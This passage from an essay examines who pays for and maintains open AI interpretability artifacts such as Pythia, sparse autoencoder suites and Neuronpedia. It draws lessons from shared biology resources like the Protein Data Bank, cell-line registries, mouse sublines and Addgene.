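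Hugging Face hosts both suites, and traffic may cost it more than disk space does. If each of Pythia-70M's 526,000 monthly downloads transferred a 140-megabyte file, this one small model would account for 74 terabytes a month. The actual figure is probably lower, since a counted download doesn't always transfer the weights. There seems to be no public estimate of what Hugging Face spends on research artifacts. It sells paid accounts and computing services, so it presumably hosts public models for free partly to attract customers.

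A small organisation, Decode Research, does much of the upkeep for SAEs. It runs the Neuronpedia website and the SAELens library. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, started Neuronpedia in 2023. When the site turned to SAEs in 2024, it had one year of funding from the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund, and Lin was its full-time engineer, designer and product developer, according to *Announcing Neuronpedia*.

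The workload has grown since then. *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025) listed 11 language models on the site. Neuronpedia's front page listed 40 in October 2026, along with more than five terabytes of activations, descriptions and other data. The site also runs language models live so that visitors can steer them, which takes computing power as well as disk space.

Lin wrote that joint projects with researchers "don't scale well" because Neuronpedia has too few engineers. Each new kind of artifact can need new features. For AxBench, the site had to let visitors search for concepts as well as SAE latents. Lin's team then paused most major changes for two months to prepare the code for publication. Other groups can now add features themselves or run their own copy of the site, and they could keep a version going if Decode Research ran out of money.

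A large release can leave a small maintainer with weeks of work. Google DeepMind announced Gemma Scope 2 on 19 December 2025 with an interactive demonstration on Neuronpedia. Nearly six weeks later, Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* that Neuronpedia was still uploading pages and latent descriptions for some of the models, and that they expected to finish in mid-February. Google had finished the weights, so people who work in code could start at once, but those who rely on the website had to wait for the remaining pages.

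SAELens depends heavily on David Chanin, whom Chanin and colleagues name as its active developer. The library had reached its sixth major version by January 2026, with a guide for updating old code. Such guides take time to write, and without them users might find that code from an older paper no longer loads the SAEs.

Neuronpedia lists Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund, AISTOF, Anthropic and Manifund among its supporters. Google isn't listed, but the list is incomplete. User donations don't seem to contribute much. *Decode*, a fundraising page for the site and the library, showed only one donor, Chanin, in October 2025.

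### Why the payers pay

Companies that release artifacts can help researchers and promote their own models at the same time. McDougall and colleagues present Gemma Scope 2 as a tool for safety research, such as studying jailbreaks and hallucinations, and Google features the suite on its web page for the Gemma models. Outside researchers who use the suite write papers about Gemma, and they may find problems that Google would otherwise have had to look for itself.

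Alibaba uses its SAEs more directly, to correct its own models. *Qwen-Scope* describes a Qwen model that answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. The team found that a latent for Chinese was strongly active, and suppressing it removed the Chinese text. They also used SAE latents during fine-tuning to reduce such language switching. If outside researchers find other uses for the SAEs, Alibaba can apply what they find to its next model for free.

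Skywork's clearest return from releasing a model is the publicity of topping a leaderboard. A company seeking publicity has good reason to pay for a strong release, but less reason to maintain an old one. This may be why Skywork left the page for its contaminated 27B model without a warning.

EleutherAI is a nonprofit that relies on grants and donated computing time. Herschander reports in *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* that its head, Stella Biderman, turned down a venture capitalist's promise to raise $100 million because EleutherAI would have had to give up its nonprofit status. That was more than 30 times its annual budget, so the budget was under about $3.3 million. At two dollars per GPU-hour, training both sets of Pythia models once would have used about a seventh of that, before any salaries. The Pythia paper's author list includes people from Stability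 AI and Booz Allen Hamilton, so other employers may have paid for some of the staff time.

Ai2 works on a larger scale. In 2025, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and the chip maker Nvidia promised it 152 million dollars over five years (75 million from NSF and 77 million from Nvidia) for OMAI, a project to build fully open models for scientists. NSF mainly argues that powerful models now cost more than university laboratories can afford, which limits what academics can study. It also wants American open models to lead the world, in line with the White House's AI Action Plan. Nvidia has a commercial interest, since the project's new cluster, which began operating in May 2026, runs on its chips.

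Corporate gifts to nonprofits can also be restricted to a single project. Google is giving Ai2 about $5 million and $1.8 million in cloud credits (Bishop, 2026, *Ai2 gets $5M from Google*) to turn NeuralGCM, Google's own AI weather model, into an open tool for projecting climate change. Ai2 plans to release the training code, which would benefit researchers outside both organisations, but it can't spend a gift like this on maintaining language model checkpoints.

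### What users pay without noticing

Free artifacts influence which models researchers study. Of the 40 models on Neuronpedia's front page, 18 came from Google and 12 from Alibaba, counting base and chat versions separately. Only three came from nonprofits (two Olmo 3 models and Pythia-70M). Company suites only partly explain this, because Gemma and Qwen are popular open models that would have attracted researchers anyway. Individuals also fill some of the gaps, as Chanin has by publishing SAEs for Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Olmo 3.

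When a company leaves an artifact out of a release, outsiders have to make it themselves or do without. Qwen-Scope covers only the base versions of the Qwen3 models. He, Wang and colleagues trained SAEs for the chat versions because those are closer to what people use, and had to find the computing power to do it.

Users also spend time working around gaps and mistakes in a release. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) re-measured dozens of published SAEs. The Gemma Scope and Llama Scope weights worked as released, but OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 needed three preprocessing steps. Qwen-Scope was harder to check because Alibaba had removed unusually long activation vectors before training but didn't publish the cutoff. Anyone who checks those SAEs has to choose a cutoff, and two groups may choose differently.

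Alibaba could have prevented this by printing one number. If 100 users each lose a working day to a question that the developer could have answered in an hour, together they lose 800 hours. The developer's budget doesn't include those hours, so it understates the work that the release requires. An undetected fault in the weights can waste far more time, because users may have to repeat whole studies after somebody finds it.

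### When a sponsor changes its mind

A change in a sponsor's plans can quickly threaten a supplier of open artifacts such as Ai2. Ai2's main backer is the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation set up under the instructions of Ai2's late founder, Paul Allen. In March 2026, GeekWire's *Microsoft hires former Ai2 CEO Ali Farhadi and key researchers* reported that the fund was replacing general annual support with a process that requires Ai2 to propose projects. People with knowledge of the situation expected the fund to favour practical applications over open foundation models. A fund spokesperson said that Ai2's work and mission would stay the same and that the fund was still developing its strategies.

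Several leading researchers left for Microsoft that month, including Hanna Hajishirzi, who co-led the OLMo project and the NSF grant. Bill Hilf, who chairs Ai2's board, told GeekWire that it is "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". Nathan Lambert, who worked on the Olmo models and RewardBench, also left that year. In Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*, he describes the institute's best work as research infrastructure and argues that scientists struggle to get support for work aimed at the public good. He also thinks fully open recipes for post-training, the stage that includes RLHF, are falling further behind those of the leading companies.

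Ai2 still releases open models. Its interim chief executive, Peter Clark, called them "fundamental to what we do" in an interview with Ai2 (2026), and all of its programmes for 2026 had funding. On 30 November 2026, Ai2 released Olmicro, a suite of five small language models with checkpoints from throughout training, meant as a more modern alternative to Pythia for researchers. The largest Olmicro model has 2.7 billion parameters, compared with 32 billion for the largest Olmo 3 model. Small models suit this kind of research, so their size is weak evidence about whether Ai2 can still afford large ones.

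Support can also end because researchers lose interest in a method. Google DeepMind had already moved away from fundamental SAE research when it released its second suite. Goodfire published SAEs for two Llama models, but Cammarata, a researcher there, now argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can study a network's own neurons without first training an SAE to untangle them. This is one researcher's working hypothesis, not a company decision. But if it convinces enough people, companies will have little reason to train new suites, and those who still use the old ones will need somebody to maintain them.

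Google released Gemma Scope and EleutherAI released Pythia under licences that let others copy and share the weights. If either stopped hosting its files, other groups could legally host copies, but they would still have to find people who could answer questions or retrain a faulty artifact.

### Corporate gifts or shared funding?

The best argument for corporate gifts is that they have produced the artifacts. Google already had the chips, the storage and text similar to its language models' training data, and a university would have struggled to assemble all three. Company teams can also decide quickly, without a grant application. The gifts haven't prevented criticism, since two of Gemma Scope's makers helped write one of the most critical studies based on it.

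Public money can pay for things that companies have little reason to provide, such as extra training seeds, open training text, and suites for models that no company wants to promote. But the government has its own priorities, which may change under a future government. In announcing OMAI, NSF stressed materials science, biology and American leadership. OMAI also depends on a company, Nvidia, for half of its money.

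Upkeep seems best funded jointly by several companies, foundations and public agencies, so that no single funder could end the work by leaving. The sums are small. One percent of OMAI's budget, about $300,000 a year, would pay for perhaps one or two engineers to maintain loading code, test new releases and keep a public list of known faults. Companies that save money by having Neuronpedia display their suites could reasonably contribute.

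A pooled fund could leave training to companies and set conditions for hosting and maintaining a suite. For example, it could require the developer to publish the exact preprocessing and name someone responsible for corrections. Companies might decline and post their weights anyway, so the fund would have to offer them something useful, such as independent testing before release. Pooled funds can also be slow, since the members have to agree on what to support.

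## What do shared resources in other sciences show?

Biologists share protein structures, living cells, mice and pieces of DNA through collections that thousands of laboratories depend on. Some of these collections already impose conditions like those a pooled fund for AI artifacts might set. In other cases, errors have spread for decades even though specialists knew about them.

### Correcting the Protein Data Bank

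The Protein Data Bank (PDB) is a public archive of the three-dimensional structures of proteins and other large biological molecules. It opened in 1971 with seven structures and now has more than 250,000, according to *Protein Data Bank (PDB) Archive* (Feng, Balasubramaniyan and colleagues, 2026). Like a trained artifact, a structure is a file of numbers, in this case the positions of atoms, and most of its users could not repeat the work that produced it.

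The Worldwide Protein Data Bank partnership, which runs the archive, requires each deposit to include a description of the experiment, the steps that led to the structure, and the authors' contact details (wwPDB, 2025). Since February 2008, depositors of X-ray structures have also had to supply the measurements behind them. Staff check every entry and raise problems with the authors. If a problem remains and the paper is already out, the PDB releases the structure with a warning attached. This takes a lot of labour, since researchers deposited 20,974 structures in 2025, or about 400 a week (RCSB PDB, *Data Deposition/Biocuration Services and Archive Management*).

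Nobody can withdraw a structure after its release. If the authors reinterpret the same measurements, the PDB publishes a new version under the same code and keeps the old one. If the measurements change too, a new entry replaces the old one, which is marked "obsolete". People can still download the obsolete file, but searching for it on the website leads to the replacement. An obsolete entry without a replacement must include the reason. In August 2025, 24 of the 25 latest entries on PDBj's *All obsoleted PDB entries* page had a replacement listed.

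Researchers correct shared data more often when corrections are easy to make. Until 2019, a revised protein structure had to be given a new code in the database, and *Improving SARS-CoV-2 structures* reports that researchers made such revisions only for really serious errors. Under the newer system, a revised structure could keep the same code. The researchers who had deposited one coronavirus protein structure were able to relabel a zinc ion as chloride, and anyone who downloaded the structure afterwards got the corrected file.

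The system works less well when the authors don't cooperate. *Duplicate entries in the Protein Data Bank* describes two entries that were still uncorrected more than two years after their authors acknowledged the duplication. In December 2009 the University of Alabama at Birmingham announced plans to retract 12 structures by one of its researchers. The PDB marked four of them as obsolete within about two months, according to wwPDB, but marked the fifth only after a journal retracted the paper in 2016. The last seven remained until May 2018, after a US government office had found research misconduct.

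Outsiders' corrections often don't reach the archive. A group that reinterprets someone else's measurements can deposit its version only with a peer-reviewed paper about the reinterpretation. Some groups publish their corrections elsewhere, and *Avoiding pitfalls when modelling ligands in macromolecular crystallography* mentions a separate database with more than 100 reinterpreted structures. Most users of the original entries are unlikely to look there.

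AI developers could easily link a replaced artifact to its replacement and state the reason. Hugging Face already keeps earlier versions of files, but it has no staff who check each model's scientific quality, and a developer can delete a repository. A deposit rule would be harder to adopt. If it required the training text, as the PDB requires the measurements, Google could not have deposited Gemma Scope, and researchers would probably have lost more than they gained. The delays at the PDB suggest that an archive of weights should let outsiders attach a warning without the developer's consent.

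### A sign error that led to five retractions

Between 2001 and 2005, Geoffrey Chang's group at the Scripps Research Institute published five papers on the structures of MsbA and EmrE, two bacterial transport proteins. All five were wrong because of a mistake in the group's own software. *Analysis of errors in the structure determination of MsbA* (Jeffrey, 2009) reconstructs what happened.

A crystal scatters X-rays into a pattern of spots, each labelled with three whole numbers $(h,k,l)$. Every spot has a partner at $(-h,-k,-l)$, and small differences in amplitude between partners help to distinguish a molecule from its mirror image:

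$$\Delta_{ano} = |F(h,k,l)| - |F(-h,-k,-l)|.$$

Chang's program swapped the two spots in each pair, so amplitudes of 102 and 100 gave a difference of −2 instead of 2. The group therefore calculated a mirror-image map of the protein, fitted a model of normal handedness into it, and connected parts of the chain in the wrong order.

Jeffrey deliberately made the same mistake with data from two other proteins, and the usual quality statistics were almost identical whether the sign was right or wrong. With sharp data (1.8 ångströms), a researcher would probably have noticed that the map fitted only mirror-image amino acids. At the first MsbA study's resolution of 4.5 ångströms, it is very hard to see even which way the protein's spirals twist.

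The MsbA model had one warning sign, a high free R factor, which measures how badly a model predicts measurements held back from the fitting. Chang's group attributed this to disorder in the crystal and fitted 16 copies of the model at once. The free R factor fell by 7 percentage points, but the gap between the errors on held-back and fitted measurements grew from 7 points to 11, a sign of overfitting. The held-back measurements also weren't fully independent of the fitted ones. The crystal contained several nearly identical copies of the molecule, so related measurements ended up on both sides of the split, much as test prompts ended up in Skywork's training data.

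Some specialists had doubts from the start. Christopher Higgins, who studied the same family of proteins, said in *Retractions unsettle structural bio* that his group "knew it was wrong, but couldn't prove why". The proof came in September 2006, when Roger Dawson and Kasper Locher published the structure of a related protein. By the time of the retractions, the five papers had 729 citations. The biochemist Gregory Petsko, quoted in *Sign Error => Five Papers Retracted* (2007), wrote that some scientists had been unable to publish results that contradicted the structures, and that at least one had been denied a grant for that reason.

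Access to the published files didn't prevent any of this. Some of the entries gave the position of only one atom per amino acid, which made the structures hard for outsiders to check. People who download weights are better off, because they have the complete artifact and can run any test on it. But their usual tests can also miss a serious fault. For example, an SAE can reconstruct activations well even though its latents mix several concepts. A new structure from another laboratory settled the question about MsbA, and the nearest equivalent for an SAE is a new training run by another group.

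Jeffrey recommends using widely tested programs instead of private ones. This makes sense for training SAEs too, although a bug in a popular library would affect many more groups than the bug in Chang's program did.

### Cell lines with the wrong label

A cell line is a population of cells that keeps dividing in the laboratory, so researchers around the world can work on the same material. The first human line, HeLa, came from the cervical cancer of Henrietta Lacks in 1951. *Genetic Insights into the Economic Toll of Cell Line Misidentification* reports that in the early years laboratories passed cells to each other informally, often in thermos flasks wrapped in newspaper. HeLa cells grow fast, so a few that get into another culture can take it over. In 1968 Stanley Gartler reported that 19 supposedly independent lines were all HeLa.

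Horbach and Halffman (2017), in *The ghosts of HeLa*, estimated how many papers such mistakes have affected. They searched for papers that cited the original description of any of 451 cell lines with no known genuine stock, or that named one of these lines in the title, abstract or keywords. They found 32,755 papers, which other papers had cited over 500,000 times. In random samples, 6.5% of the hits were false alarms, but the real number is probably higher than 32,755 because many papers name their cells only in the methods section, which the search didn't cover.

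Scientists often keep using a cell line after it has been shown to be misidentified. In 2001 researchers showed that ALVA-31, supposedly a distinct prostate cancer line, was actually another one called PC-3. Horbach and Halffman found 22 later papers that referred to ALVA-31. Twenty had used the cells, and only two papers mentioned the mix-up. One group repeated its experiment on PC-3 to check that the result wasn't peculiar to ALVA-31, but the two were the same line. An AI researcher who checks a result on a second reward model from the same pretraining run makes a milder version of this mistake.

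Not all these papers are wrong, since some experiments would work with almost any human cell. But *Cell line authentication* (Souren, Fusenig and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that research groups spent about $990 million on 9,894 papers that used just two of the HeLa-contaminated lines.

Some journals now require authors to check the identity of their cell lines. The *International Journal of Cancer*, where Souren works, has asked for proof, usually a DNA profile, since 2010. Between July 2018 and June 2021, its staff checked 747 manuscripts that used 4,138 human lines and found that at least 216 lines (5.2%) were misidentified. They also followed up 63 manuscripts that they had rejected or sent back because of serious cell line problems. Other journals published 50 of these, and 45 still included the bad data. In five cases, data from a known false line reappeared under a different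 line's name.

Warning people earlier may work better. Some journals ask authors to include a Research Resource Identifier (RRID) for each cell line, which they must look up on a website that flags problematic lines. *Incidences of problematic cell lines are lower in papers that use RRIDs* (Babic, Capes-Davis and colleagues, 2019) reports that about 8.7% of the cell lines detected in a search of about two million papers were on the list of problematic lines, compared with 3.3% in papers that used the identifiers. Careful authors may be more likely to use identifiers, so the warning may not explain the whole difference. The difference doesn't seem to come from better journals, though, because the journals that published these papers had about the same overall rate of problematic lines as the rest.

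Volunteers at the International Cell Line Authentication Committee (ICLAC) maintain the central list of misidentified cell lines. They review the test data and history of each sample before adding a line (ICLAC, *Did you notice the name change?*). The February 2026 version lists 608 misidentified lines, 145 of which are actually HeLa (Weiskirchen, 2026, *ICLAC Has Released Version 14 of Its Misidentified Cell Line Register*). New mix-ups keep happening. The testing company NorthGene found that 4.7% of the established human lines it checked in 2024 were misidentified, as were 2.4% in 2025, and none of the affected lines were on ICLAC's list (Ralston and Haskayne, 2026, *Cell line authentication*). The drop may not reflect a general improvement, since the company tests only cells that customers choose to send.

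Model weights are much easier to identify than cell lines. Anyone can check whether two copies of a file match in seconds by comparing their checksums, short codes that depend on every bit of the contents, whereas checking a cell line takes a DNA test. But a checksum can't show whether a model is labeled correctly. Pythia's "deduplicated" 2.8B model was probably trained on the wrong version of the Pile, and comparing checksums wouldn't reveal the error because all correct copies of the model have the same one.

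AI researchers have no equivalent of ICLAC's list, but a few volunteers could start one. Loading software such as SAELens could then print a short warning whenever somebody loaded an SAE with a known problem, as the identifier website does, so users would see it before they began their experiments. The volunteers would still have to decide what counts as a problem, which is easy for a wrong training set but a matter of judgement for a disputed L0.

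### Two mice called C57BL/6

Inbred laboratory mice are meant to be nearly identical so that different labs can compare results. The most widely used strain is C57BL/6, but the name covers more than 20 sublines. Breeders have kept two of them, C57BL/6J and C57BL/6NJ, apart since 1951, and each has picked up its own mutations. *Genetic quality*, a review, reports 36 small differences in their protein-coding DNA. The NJ mice carry a mutation that damages their sight, and the J mice lack part of a gene called *Nnt*, which affects how they handle sugar.

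*Genetic quality* describes a case in which the choice of mouse subline reversed a result. Researchers removed a gene called JNK2 from NJ mice and gave the animals substances that damage the liver. The altered mice had more liver damage than ordinary J mice, which suggested that JNK2 protects the liver. But they had less damage than ordinary NJ mice, which showed that losing the gene was protective. The first comparison was misleading because NJ mice are more sensitive to these substances than J mice, so the extra damage came from the subline and not from losing the gene.

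Breeding can also mix the two branches. *Metabolic differences and differentially expressed genes between C57BL/6J and C57BL/6N mice substrains* notes that a large international programme has produced over 5,000 lines of genetically altered mice from the N branch. But to activate the alterations, researchers usually cross these mice with mice from the J branch. *Rapid Knockout and Reporter Mouse Line Generation and Breeding Colony Establishment* warns that even after ten generations of crossing with J mice, a stretch of N DNA remains around the altered gene. A researcher could then attribute the effect of a neighbouring gene to the one under study.

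Researchers have been slow to respond to differences between mouse sublines. In 2001 one team found that a commercially sold subline lacked a large piece of DNA, and in 2005 another traced the J mice's trouble processing sugar to *Nnt*. *Parallel universes of Black Six biology* reports that researchers largely ignored repeated calls to use exact strain names. The subline doesn't matter in every study. *In vivo Polycystin-1 interactome using a novel Pkd1 knock-in mouse model* compared mice with and without working *Nnt* in two models of kidney disease and found no significant difference in severity, although some groups had only six or seven animals. Nobody can tell in advance which studies the subline will affect, so it is better to report the exact name every time.

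A published file of weights doesn't mutate when copied, but one name can still refer to different weights, especially when users upload compressed or fine-tuned copies under similar names. As with mice, the remedy is to report the exact version, which is easier for weights because Hugging Face already supplies the identifier.

Restart experiments with Pythia closely parallel the JNK2 case. They need a control run on the same machines as the experimental run, because EleutherAI trained its final weights on different machines, just as the J mice came from a different genetic background.

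### Who pays for a plasmid?

A plasmid is a small ring of DNA that biologists use to carry genes into cells. Laboratories once had to ask each other for copies, but many now order them from Addgene, a nonprofit founded in 2004. Its collection has over 125,000 plasmids from more than 5,600 laboratories, according to FEBS Network's *Addgene*. Addgene charges universities and nonprofits $89 per plasmid and companies at least $231, plus shipping.

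Besides postage, Addgene's plasmid fee pays for sequencing to check the DNA, storage at two sites, customer service and the legal agreements between institutions, according to its page *Is there a cost for requesting plasmids*. Fees from popular plasmids therefore help pay for the upkeep of the collection. The Protein Data Bank charges users nothing and depends on grants.

Addgene's income also depends partly on public funding. It uses grants to start new projects, such as an antibody collection funded by the US National Institutes of Health, according to Addgene's *Sponsors and Supporters*. In an interview for Pulse 2.0's *Addgene*, its president, Chonnettia Jones, said she was deeply concerned about recent cuts to American science funding, because Addgene receives grants and works with federally funded researchers. Many of its customers presumably pay the $89 out of grants too, so cuts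 could reduce its sales and its own grants at the same time.

Charging for each copy of a model's weights would be difficult. A biologist who wants a plasmid needs somebody to grow it, check it and mail it, but anyone who has downloaded an openly licensed model can pass on a perfect copy for almost nothing. If Hugging Face charged for Pythia, another site would soon offer it free. A fee would also discourage students and people who only want to try something out.

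Addgene's practice of charging companies more is easier to copy. Companies that release suites could pay a fee when they deposit the files, and universities could pay less or nothing. The collection could use the fees to maintain the files long term and to test them, much as Addgene sequences its plasmids.

### Collections that test trained models

Some scientists already share trained models through collections with entry requirements. The Caffe Model Zoo, one of the first large collections of trained networks, began in 2014 around Caffe, an image-recognition program from the University of California, Berkeley. Contributors posted a description of each model with a link to its weights and a checksum, which let users confirm that they had received the right file. The zoo didn't test whether the models performed as described.

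Two later collections in biology added automated tests. Kipoi collects models that make predictions from DNA sequences. Contributors supply the code that prepares the data and a small example, and a program checks that the model installs and runs. The BioImage Model Zoo collects models that analyse microscope images. Its contributors provide a test image and the expected output, and the software checks that the model reproduces that output. This check is particularly useful because biologists run the models in several programs, any of which could prepare an image slightly differently.

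Tests like these would work for SAEs with little change. For reward models, checking a fixed conversation against its expected score would catch a duplicated start token. The tests would take seconds or minutes for most artifacts, so they could run again whenever a library such as SAELens changes.

Such a test can't detect a bad training run, because a badly trained SAE reproduces its own output perfectly. Whether it detects a wrong upload depends on where the expected output comes from. When EleutherAI posted the wrong weights for the standard Pythia-2.8B model, a test based on outputs saved during training would have failed, but one based on outputs generated from the uploaded files would have passed.
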